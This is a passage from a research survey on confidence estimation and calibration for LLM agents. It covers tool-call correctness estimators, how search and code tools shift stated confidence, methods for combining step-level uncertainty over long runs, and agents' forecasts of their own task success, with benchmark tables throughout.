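The three baselines use only the raw confidence. The first leaves it unchanged. The second sorts training calls into 25 bins by raw confidence and replaces each new score with the share of correct calls in its bin. The third uses a smooth curve instead of bins.

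Subramani and colleagues compared the estimators by how useful they are for deciding which calls to run. A correct call earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points, and not running a call earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the call is correct, running it is worthwhile when

$$p-(1-p)\,c>0,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

For a weather lookup, $c$ might be 1/9, and the program should run any call with $p$ above 0.1. For deleting files, $c$ might be 9, and $p$ would have to exceed 0.9. The researchers call the average number of points the expected tool-calling utility. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on 750 test requests involving 50 tools, with a random forest as the MICE classifier:

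| Estimator | Smoothed ECE | Utility, $c=1/9$ | Utility, $c=1$ | Utility, $c=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.184 | 0.351 | 0.015 | −0.323 |
| Raw confidence, corrected with bins | 0.041 | 0.356 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| Raw confidence, corrected with a curve | 0.039 | 0.356 | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| MICE | 0.040 | 0.356 | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| MICE, tools not seen in training | 0.065 | 0.349 | 0.011 | −0.016 |

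Uncorrected token probabilities were harmful when mistakes were heavily penalized. The two corrections fixed the calibration but scored zero in the high-risk setting, the same as never running a call. MICE was no better calibrated than the corrected probabilities, so its gain must come from separating correct calls from wrong ones. Results were similar for two other Llama models.

The gain is still small compared with what is possible. If the methods ran nearly every call in the low-risk setting, a score of 0.356 implies that about 42% of the calls were correct. A method that ran only the correct calls would score about 0.42 at any level of risk, while MICE scored 0.100 and 0.024 at the higher levels.

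The last row shows how well the classifier works on tools it wasn't trained on. The researchers trained it on 49 tools, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 50. MICE did about as well overall as the corrected baselines, which had data from every tool. In the high-risk setting, however, the utility was negative for all three models, so running no calls would have been better.

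All the requests came from one synthetic dataset. A call counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference, so a differently worded call with the same effect counted as wrong. Even a correct call may return a wrong or irrelevant result, which MICE can't detect because it makes its estimate before the tool runs.

### Is the final answer right?

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the effect of tool use on a model's stated confidence depends on the kind of tool. An evidence tool, such as web search, returns information that may be incomplete, irrelevant or wrong. A verification tool, such as a code interpreter, carries out an operation and returns feedback, such as a result or an error message.

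Their pilot study used one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three set-ups. In the first, the model answered without tools. In the second, its prompt included instructions for using a tool. In the third, the researchers also trained it by reinforcement learning to use the tool well. The tool was search for factual questions and code execution for mathematics problems.

Their measure is the mean confidence on incorrect predictions (MCIP):

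$$\text{MCIP}=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}c_i$$

Here $W$ is the set of questions that the model got wrong in all three set-ups, and $c_i$ is its stated confidence. Using the same questions throughout prevents a change in which questions the model gets wrong from affecting the comparison. Each cell gives accuracy, then MCIP:

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool by prompting | Tool with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
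| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5%, 0.879 | 34.3%, 0.901 | 43.1%, 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7%, 0.859 | 22.4%, 0.911 | 27.4%, 0.967 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4%, 0.971 | 48.6%, 0.913 | 77.0%, 0.890 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2%, 0.968 | 4.4%, 0.915 | 18.2%, 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7%, 0.968 | 5.8%, 0.904 | 19.8%, 0.879 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, even when the results don't answer the question. The model may then become more confident just because it searched, or because a page shares words with the question without supporting the answer.

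Error messages can help a model lower its confidence in wrong answers. Suppose a model has an even chance of being right, and its code produces an error in 60% of cases where the answer is wrong and 10% where it is right. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the answer is right should fall to 14% after an error and rise to 69% after a clean run. The model's average confidence in wrong answers should therefore be 36% instead of 50%. If a search returns pages 98% of the time whether the answer is right or wrong, getting pages should leave the chance at 50%, and only the content of the pages is informative.

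An earlier observation in *SMARTCAL* (2024) fits this explanation. A model asked to rate its tool use tended to state 80% confidence whenever it used search, and a fixed score can't reflect what the search found.

The pilot study doesn't test this explanation directly, though. It used search and code on different questions, so the difference could come from the subject, facts or mathematics, instead of the tool. Without tools, the model's confidence in its wrong answers was also higher on mathematics, at about 0.97, than on facts, at 0.86 to 0.88, so it had little room to rise on mathematics. Comparing confidence after failed and error-free runs of code on similar problems would be more informative.

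Training also complicates the comparison. On Natural Questions, adding search by prompting raised MCIP by only 0.022, and the other 0.047 came with reinforcement learning. That training rewarded correct answers and the right format but not honest confidence, so the training itself may have made the model more confident. For code, prompting alone produced most of the drop in MCIP on MATH-500, but it also reduced accuracy by 15 points, so the model may have been less confident partly because it used the tool badly.

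MCIP's most important limit is that it leaves out correct answers. If search raised confidence even more on those, right and wrong answers would be easier to tell apart. MCIP is also a poor guide to overall calibration. Without search, the model was right on 15.5% of Natural Questions and had an average confidence of 0.879 on the shared wrong answers. If it was about as confident on the rest, its ECE was around 0.72. Xuan and colleagues report an ECE of 0.528 for the trained search model, so calibration probably improved, because accuracy rose much more than confidence. On HotpotQA, the same estimate gives 0.67 without search, while the reported ECE with search is 0.699. Search may therefore reduce the average gap between confidence and accuracy in some cases while making the remaining errors harder to notice.

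The researchers then developed a training method, CAR, to make such agents better calibrated, but they tested it only on models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

### Evidence from larger models and other tasks

Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, a paper updated with experiments from August 2026, tested four larger models on 783 factual questions about events before the models' knowledge cut-offs. Each model answered with and without its built-in web search and stated its confidence:

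| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | ECE without search | ECE with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 0.08 | 0.21 |

The figures as they stand don't support Kale's conclusion that search makes models systematically overconfident, which would extend the pilot study's finding to much larger models. A model that was certain of every answer would have an ECE equal to its error rate, which for GPT-5 with search is 0.093. Overconfidence alone therefore can't produce its reported ECE of 0.17, or the ECEs reported for the other three models. Either some of the stated confidences were too low, or the accuracy and ECE figures cover different answers.

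Another of Kale's results makes the second possibility more likely. Without access to search, GPT-5 got 418 of the questions it had chosen to search for wrong, but its overall accuracy without search implies only about 192 errors across all questions. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the experiment is weak evidence about how search affects calibration.

Other results suggest that the effect of search depends on the task. *TimeSeek* (2026), a test of agents that forecast events, found that search helped consistently with questions about economics and sports but was often neutral or harmful for politics and for science and technology. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to judge how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Models with search were right 89.3% of the time, compared with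 48.7% for reasoning models without it. However, models can look up the experts' confidence, which they can't do for the chance that their own answers are right.

Signals other than stated confidence can also fail with tools. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) computed confidence from the entropy of token probabilities for six models with up to 14 billion parameters. On GAIA, a set of questions that require tools, the average ECE was 0.790, far higher than on any of the paper's reasoning tests. Much of that is due to low accuracy, since an overconfident model can have an ECE of 0.790 only if it gets at least 79% of its answers wrong. But correctness depended on entropy and also directly on whether the first round of tool calls succeeded. A record of which calls failed could therefore add information that token probabilities lack.

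## How should confidence in single steps be combined over a long task?

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, but the user mainly wants to know whether the whole task will succeed. A developer who has a confidence score for each step must either combine the scores into one number or ask the model directly how confident it is that the whole task will succeed.

### Step-level and trajectory-level uncertainty

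*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into turns. At turn $i$ the agent takes an action $A_i$, such as a tool call or a question to the user, and receives an observation $O_i$. The state $E_i$ contains the conversation so far and any database that the agent can change. $E_0$ is the task and $O_0$ is the user's first message. Together, $A_i$, $E_i$ and $O_i$ make up the turn $\mathcal F_i$.

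Step-level uncertainty is $U(\mathcal F_i\mid\mathcal F_{i-1})$, the uncertainty of one turn given what came before. Trajectory-level uncertainty is $U(\mathcal F_{\le T})$, the uncertainty of all $T$ turns together. If $U$ is an entropy or a negative log-probability, the parts add up:

$$U(\mathcal F_{\le T})=U(E_0,O_0)+\sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl[U(A_i\mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1})+U(O_i\mid A_i,E_i)\bigr]$$

This sum measures how predictable the run was, not how likely it was to succeed. An agent that chooses at random between two equally good search phrases adds uncertainty, but the run is no more likely to fail. Oh and colleagues therefore also require a useful measure to be lower, on average, for runs that succeed than for runs that fail.

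Most methods leave out the user's request and the observations, and combine only the agent's confidence in its own actions. These are the results of four simple rules for three invented runs:

| Rule | 4 steps at 0.95 | 20 steps at 0.95 | 19 steps at 0.99, one in the middle at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

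The mean is highest for the run with a step that will probably fail. The minimum reflects that step but not how many other steps could have failed. The last step's confidence can take the earlier steps into account, because the model has read them by then. Multiplying confidences is the same as adding uncertainties when uncertainty is defined as $U=-\log c$. Of the four rules, only the product can be read as the chance that every step succeeds, and that reading depends on strong assumptions.

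### How errors compound

Suppose a task takes twenty steps and each one succeeds with probability 0.95. If errors are independent and final, the chance of success is $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. If the agent repairs 80% of its errors, only 1% of steps do lasting damage, and the chance rises to

$$(1-0.05\times0.2)^{20}=0.99^{20}\approx0.82$$

A step confidence of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated in both cases, so it can't tell the developer which figure is right.

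Even without repairs, the answer depends on how errors are spread across runs. If they all fall in the same 5% of runs, 95% of runs succeed. If every run has exactly one error, at a random step, each step still succeeds 95% of the time but no run does. The correct product, as Lin and colleagues point out, uses the chance that each step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did:

$$\Pr(\text{all steps succeed})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(Y_t=1\mid Y_1=\dots=Y_{t-1}=1)$$

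Here $Y_t$ is 1 if step $t$ succeeds. A model that rates each step separately doesn't necessarily estimate these probabilities.

Small errors in step confidence also compound when the confidences are multiplied. Over 20 steps, an agent that states 0.97 when the true rate is 0.95 gets a product of 0.54 instead of 0.36. Lin and colleagues tested this on chains of four unrelated questions, where a chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product of the four confidences. In the one condition where errors were detectably correlated, overconfidence in single answers had about ten times the effect of the correlation (0.468 against 0.048).

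Errors have little opportunity to spread between unrelated questions, so the researchers also used ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. A planning program calculated how many steps remained, and a step counted as correct if it didn't increase that number. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the observed success rates of the first 20 steps gave an estimate that 49% of runs would have no wrong step by then, but the actual figure was 62%. The estimate was too low because errors clustered in the same runs.

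The agents often repaired their errors but still usually failed the task. Of Qwen's runs with an error, 60% later returned to the remaining plan length they had before the first error, but only 10% succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps used to undo the damage, although harder tasks could also cause both more errors and more failures. The figure of 0.82 above assumes that repairs take no extra steps, which was not true here. The reported totals imply that about 78% of the runs without a wrong step succeeded, so avoiding wrong steps didn't guarantee success either.

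### When a product only measures length

If an agent states about the same confidence $c$ at each of $T$ steps, the product is about $c^T$, which ranks runs only by their number of steps. This ranking can still get a good AUROC because long runs often fail. In ALFWorld, Qwen averaged 16 steps on the easiest type of task and succeeded 97% of the time. On the hardest type, it averaged 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time.

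An obvious way to test a confidence signal is to compare it with a step count as a predictor of success. Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted success only from the number of steps taken so far. They excluded the final number of steps, which is unknown while the agent is still working and can reveal the outcome. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, 77% of three-step runs succeeded, compared with 13% of runs that reached the six-step limit.

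At every step, the agent stated its confidence in the current action and in the final success of the task. The researchers compared the stated task confidence, the running product of step confidences and the step count. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE, with all steps of all runs pooled and scored against the final outcome:

| Task and model | Stated task confidence | Product of step confidences | Step count |
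|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591, 0.125 | 0.630, 0.084 | 0.562, 0.046 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533, 0.209 | 0.732, 0.193 | 0.755, 0.021 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293, 0.650 | 0.662, 0.093 | 0.768, 0.009 |

The step count had the lowest ECE throughout, but it was fitted to labelled runs, so AUROC is the fairer comparison. On HotpotQA, the product ranked runs better than the step count, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On ALFWorld, the product's AUROC was much higher than on HotpotQA, but it was no better than the step count's for Qwen and worse for Llama. Llama's stated task confidence tended to be higher in failed runs than in successful ones.

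The order changed again when Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same HotpotQA questions. Its runs were short and similar in length, so step count ranked them no better than chance (0.495), and both confidence signals did better. Gemini was right more often than Qwen2.5-32B (72% vs. 66%), but its stated task confidence had an ECE of 0.248, twice Qwen's.

The pooled ECE also hides changes during a run. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's task confidence was 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. On ALFWorld, task confidence over the last ten steps was too high by 42 points for Qwen and 83 for Llama, while both models' confidence in single steps was too low throughout. A correction fitted to step confidence would therefore raise task confidence that was already too high.

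### Giving some steps more weight

A mistake that sends the agent down the wrong path matters more than an awkwardly worded search. In Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, multiply each step's uncertainty $U_i$ by a weight $W_i$ and take the root mean square over all $N$ steps:

$$U_{\text{agent}}=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_iU_i)^2}$$

$U_i$ comes from the average log-probability of the tokens in the step. Squaring gives a few very uncertain steps more influence than a plain mean would. The weight depends on two distances, which a small language model estimates from the text. One is how far the run has moved from the question, and the other is how poorly the latest observation matches the action. In the simplest version, the weight is the sum of the two distances. In the full version, a hidden Markov model, trained on hand-labelled runs,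 uses the sequence of distances to estimate whether the agent is on track, moderately off track or far off track.

The researchers tested agents based on two Llama 3 models and GPT-4o on three sets of questions, with access to Wikipedia or Google. These are the averages over the nine combinations:

| Rule | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last step only | 0.626 |
| Mean | 0.653 |
| Root mean square, equal weights | 0.668 |
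| More weight to later steps | 0.687 |
| Weights from the two distances | 0.726 |
| Weights from the hidden Markov model | 0.735 |

Most of the gain comes from the distances, and the hand-labelled training adds only 0.009. The distances don't use the agent's token probabilities, so part of the gain may come from spotting irrelevant search results. The benefit also varied by model and dataset. Compared with equal weights, the full method raised AUROC from 0.584 to 0.787 for the smaller Llama model on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts. For GPT-4o on HotpotQA, it lowered AUROC slightly, from 0.782 to 0.778.

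### Separating inherited uncertainty

A step can look certain only because an earlier, uncertain choice has already settled it. Suppose an agent chooses one of two files at random and then edits whichever file it opened. In any single run the edit looks certain, but over many runs it is split evenly between the files. *UProp* (2025) calls a decision's own uncertainty intrinsic and the part it inherits from earlier decisions extrinsic. With one earlier decision, the split is

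$$H(A_2)=H(A_2\mid A_1)+I(A_2;A_1)$$

In the example, the intrinsic part $H(A_2\mid A_1)$ is 0. The extrinsic part is the mutual information $I(A_2;A_1)$, which measures how much the first choice reveals about the second. Here it equals $\log 2$, or 0.69. UProp estimates it by sampling several paths and calculating how much more often the decisions in each path occur together than they would by chance.

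Sampling is difficult in practice because each extra path requires another run, and an agent that sends a message or deletes a file can't simply repeat the task under the same conditions. Uncertainty inherited from an earlier step isn't always a risk, since both files might be acceptable.

### Replacing the chain with a graph

SAUP and UProp treat a run as a sequence, but a step may depend on something that happened much earlier. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, represent a run as a graph. The nodes are user messages, reasoning steps, tool calls and observations. The links connect the current step to earlier events that it follows, repeats, extends or reacts to, and a further link compares it with the original task. Their method, RUPA, gives each link a weight:

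$$w_{it}=\text{reliability}\times\text{strength}\times0.8^{\,\text{age}-1}$$

Repeating an earlier action has a strength of 0.95, reacting to an error 0.85, and merely following the previous step 0.35. If the reliabilities are equal, an action that the agent repeats from four steps ago has a weight of 0.49 and counts more than the step just before. The risk score for the current step is

$$R_t=U_t+0.7\,G_t+0.3\,m_t$$

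Here $U_t$ is the step's own uncertainty, $G_t$ is the weighted average of the scores of linked events, with a penalty for drifting from the task, and $m_t$ is a fading average of all earlier scores.

Ma and colleagues tested six open-weight models on $\tau^2$-bench (customer service), Terminal-Bench 2 (work in a command line) and GAIA (questions that require tools). Tracer is another method that combines warning signs over a whole run. These are the average AUROCs over the six models:

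| Method | $\tau^2$-bench | Terminal-Bench 2 | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Sequence probability | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| SAUP | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Tracer | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| UProp | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| RUPA | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

RUPA was best in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, usually by a small margin. The links themselves seem to matter, since replacing them with random ones lowered the average AUROC for the model MiniMax-M2.7 from 0.718 to 0.681, about as much as removing the graph did.

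RUPA was compared with five other methods, but none was a simple step count, and that comparison may be needed. RUPA adds each step's own uncertainty to an average of earlier scores, so the total can keep rising even when every step is equally uncertain. A second experiment suggests that RUPA measures more than length. At each step, the agent sampled several possible actions and took the one with the lowest risk score. All the candidates came at the same point in the run, so run length couldn't affect which one was chosen. Averaged over four models, success on Terminal-Bench 2 was 13% with random choices, 18% with Tracer and 22% with RUPA.

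### Uncertainty from outside the model

All of these methods start mainly from the agent's own probabilities, but a run can also fail because of what the agent receives. For an agent that rebooks flights, uncertainty can enter in at least four other places:

| Source | Example | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | The user asks for "an earlier flight" without naming a day | A clarifying question |
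| User | The user gives the wrong booking number | A request for confirmation |
| Tool | A search returns out-of-date prices | A second query or another source |
| Environment | Someone else takes the last seat | A fresh check just before booking |

*Lost in Communication* describes "vanishing uncertainty", in which the uncertainty signal weakens when one agent passes information to another. The second agent may then treat a doubtful answer as settled.

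Oh and colleagues tested whether an agent's own model can estimate the uncertainty of a user's messages. On $\tau^2$-bench, another language model plays the user, so its token probabilities are available for comparison. The agent's model assigned clearly different probabilities to the same messages. A separate model, prompted to predict what the user or tool would return next, often gave closer estimates.

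They also tested how well the agent's average uncertainty over its own actions predicts failure. GPT-4.1 and the open-weight model Kimi-K2.5 each tried 114 retail tasks, such as exchanging an order, and 114 telecom tasks, such as restoring mobile data. The researchers averaged the negative log-probability, the entropy or the stated confidence over each run:

| Model and domain | Success rate | AUROC, log-probability | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, stated confidence |
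|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

No signal was best throughout, and most were close to chance. The last row is especially weak evidence, because a success rate of 96.5% on 114 tasks leaves only four failures. The test also used only the mean, so we can't tell whether a product, a minimum or the last step would have worked better. The choice of model may matter more than the choice of rule. In Ma and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark, the AUROC of plain entropy ranged from 0.49 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.82 for Gemma 4 31B, a much wider range than that of the six methods' averages.

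In the telecom tasks, average uncertainty even fell more sharply near the end of failed runs than of successful ones. Oh and colleagues argue that averaging ignores what kind of action the agent takes. An agent that guesses the user's travel date may be more confident than one that asks, even though asking is safer. They propose keeping a running total of uncertainty. When the agent asks a question or looks something up, and that action is consistent with the evidence, they would subtract the information it gains. For every other action, they would add uncertainty. The total could then fall during a run, but this requires a reliable way to classify each action and to measure how much the reply revealed about the user's request. They sketch how to do both but don't test it.

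## Can an agent foresee its own failure?

A warning is most useful early, when a person can take over before the agent has spent much time or changed anything. But an agent has more information at the end of a task, when it has seen the results of its actions. On text questions, Kale found that stated confidence was usually slightly better after answering than before, but *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) cites two studies in which many models were more overconfident after answering. The results for agents conflict more sharply.

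Forecasting failure is also different from noticing that a task is impossible, because an agent can fail at tasks that are possible. In a test reported in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), an agent recognized 84% of the blocked tasks as impossible.

### Before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared forecasts at all three stages. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software issues that take an average of 107 changed lines across four files to fix. One agent attempted each task, and a separate agent built on the same model forecast whether it would succeed. The forecasting agent could read and search the code but not run it, and it saw different things at each stage:

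- **Before:** the description of the issue and the original code.
- **During:** the record of the run after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps.
- **After:** the issue and the finished patch (the proposed change to the code), already applied.

A fourth version also came after the task but told the agent to look for bugs before giving its forecast. These are the results for everything except the forecasts made during the run:

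| Model | Success rate | Mean forecast: before, review, bug-finding | AUROC: before, review, bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70%, 73%, 61% | 0.62, 0.58, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99%, 77%, 62% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64%, 61%, 47% | 0.64, 0.55, 0.64 |

All the forecasts were far too high on average. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%.

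Forecasts made before the task ranked tasks slightly better than reviews of the finished patch, although the reviewer had more information. The differences are small for a test of this size. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval for the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the task and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. The early forecast did better for all three models, but this would happen about one time in eight even if the two methods were equally good. It would happen more often if the errors in the three results are correlated, which is likely because all three models attempted the same tasks.

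Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one example, an agent had to add support for a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the attempt, it forecast a 45% chance of success because it wasn't sure of the exact name the browser engine used for the setting. After reading a tidy patch, the reviewing agent put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

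The forecasts made during the run moved in the opposite direction:

| Model | Mean forecast at 25%, 50%, 75% | AUROC at 25%, 50%, 75% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Kaddour and colleagues call this drop "cold feet". It was nearly as large for runs that succeeded as for runs that failed, so it mostly didn't help tell them apart. Gemini's AUROC rose, but with only 22 successes, that could be due to chance. The drop did improve calibration, because the earlier forecasts had been too high. For GPT-5.2-Codex, ECE at the 75% mark was 0.19, lower than for any of its forecasts before or after the task, even though its AUROC was close to chance.

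Claude's average forecast of success was 17% three quarters of the way through the runs and 61% for the finished patches, although the same model made both forecasts. A record full of false starts seems to lower the forecast, and a clean patch seems to raise it whether or not the patch works. The prompts may also contribute to the difference, since the one used during the runs asked about signs of confusion.

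### What a bug-finding prompt changes

In an ordinary review, the model judges whether a patch is correct, which may lead it to look for reasons to approve the patch. The bug-finding prompt tells the model to look for edge cases, gaps and ways the patch could fail before giving a probability. In one task, a website had to return a new identifier with its search results, and the proposed patch failed. The ordinary review had treated the patch as a sensible one-line addition and given it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding review gave it 25%, because a later function would still leave the identifier out.

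On average, the prompt reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from 23 to 52 cents.

Lower forecasts improve calibration whenever a model is overconfident, even if the model has found nothing new. To check for this, Kaddour and colleagues compared the average drop for patches that worked and patches that failed:

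| Model | Drop for working patches | Drop for failed patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt only shifted the forecasts down. Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits a curve to the scores, gave the ordinary review an ECE of 0.01, much better than the prompt's 0.30. For Gemini and Claude, the forecasts fell more for failed patches than for successful ones, as they should if the models were finding real bugs. But neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude), so the prompt has not yet been shown to improve ranking.

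An ECE of 0.01 doesn't make the corrected forecasts useful for choosing which patches to check, because the fitted curve probably gives nearly every patch a chance close to the overall success rate of 35%. The Brier skill score makes this problem visible by comparing a set of forecasts with the constant forecast $p$, the overall success rate:

$$\text{BSS}=1-\frac{\text{Brier}}{p(1-p)}$$

A skill score of 0 means no better than the constant forecast. Even with the bug-finding prompt, the skill scores calculated from the reported Brier scores are −0.36 for GPT-5.2-Codex, −1.97 for Gemini and −0.32 for Claude. Someone who knew only each model's success rate could have made better forecasts than the model did. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) similarly found that, for token-probability scores on shorter programs, recalibration greatly reduced the Brier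 score but left the skill score close to zero.

### Forecasts by the agent at work

Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself, rather than a separate one, to estimate its chance of success. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software issues. Each agent could run code and make up to 70 tool calls. It estimated its chance of resolving the issue after every call and gave a final estimate after submitting its solution. The researchers told the models in the prompt that the test measured the accuracy of these estimates, not success at the task.

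Most models' estimates did not improve as the agents learned more about each task, though the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting than after the first tool call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off.

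The Sonnet models' AUROC first rose and then fell below where it had started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which separated successes from failures. It rose more slowly on tasks they would fail, but it kept rising, and the separation shrank. Several of the models then distinguished successes from failures better when they reviewed the submitted solution.

Easy tasks finishing early can't explain this rise in overconfidence, because every average covers all the tasks. When an agent submitted its solution before the 70th call, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward. Lin and colleagues also found that agents were most overconfident late in their runs, but they compared confidence at each step with the success rate of the runs that had reached it. Their longest runs mostly failed, so part of the growing gap comes from a falling success rate rather than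 rising confidence.

The reasoning models in Barkan and colleagues' test were no better than the others at predicting success or updating their estimates. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compared the scores agents predicted for themselves with the scores they got on long, specialised tasks. It found that reasoning effort made almost no difference to the prediction error, but giving the agents more information about the task reduced it.

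### Why web research is hard to forecast midway

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied forecasts on web search tasks, which can go badly for an hour and then succeed with one lucky query. Five open-weight models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, answered questions from BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online), its Chinese-language counterpart and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). Each model tried every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per run. At each step the researchers recorded the model's stated confidence and four measures based on token probabilities.

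At the last step, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, no signal was above 0.60, and at 90% none had reached 0.70. Combining the signals in a trained classifier didn't help. Using the lowest confidence stated so far raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62.

One rule flags a run as a likely failure whenever stated confidence is below 90%. Halfway through, this rule caught 96% of the failures, but it flagged so many runs that only 64% of them failed, compared with 62% of all runs. At the last step, it caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs failed.

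The stated probabilities of success averaged 77% halfway through the runs and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. The final probability is good for ranking runs, but on average it overstates the chance of success.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak signal at the halfway point to path switching, in which an agent gives up one line of search and starts another. In one run, the agent had to find a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched first for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters with a Nobel-winning student, and found the right man only when it combined the clues. Before then, it had reported confidence between 55% and 70%, mostly in searches it later abandoned.

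The researchers detected switches by looking for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. Just before the last switch, confidence was almost unrelated to success. Five steps after that switch, AUROC for one model, GLM-4.7, had risen from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

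The rise within each group shows that question difficulty can't be the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that switching is the cause. Nobody can identify the last switch until the run ends, and the steps after it are also the closest to the answer. Confidence might instead become informative because the agent has found a page that confirms or rules out its guess. Comparing runs with and without switches, at the same distance from the end, would better separate the two explanations.

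The wording of the prompt also matters. In the main prompt used during the run, the researchers asked how likely the current step was to return useful information, not whether the final answer would be right. A model could answer that question perfectly and still forecast the final result poorly. The researchers therefore tried two other prompts asking for the chance that the current path would lead to the correct answer. The pattern was similar, with weak forecasts early and a sharp improvement at the end, but they tested this on only one model and two sets of questions. Because these prompts were still about the current path, a low number could be reasonable even in a run that would succeed, if the agent was expected to change course.

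Questions about the present may be easier. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) measured how well eight models' confidence separated correct self-assessments from wrong ones during a task. All eight models' confidence separated them better when the models judged their current progress than when they judged what the latest step had changed.

Forecasts were better midway on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. These are the AUROCs for stated confidence:

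| Model | 20% of the run | 50% | 70% | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

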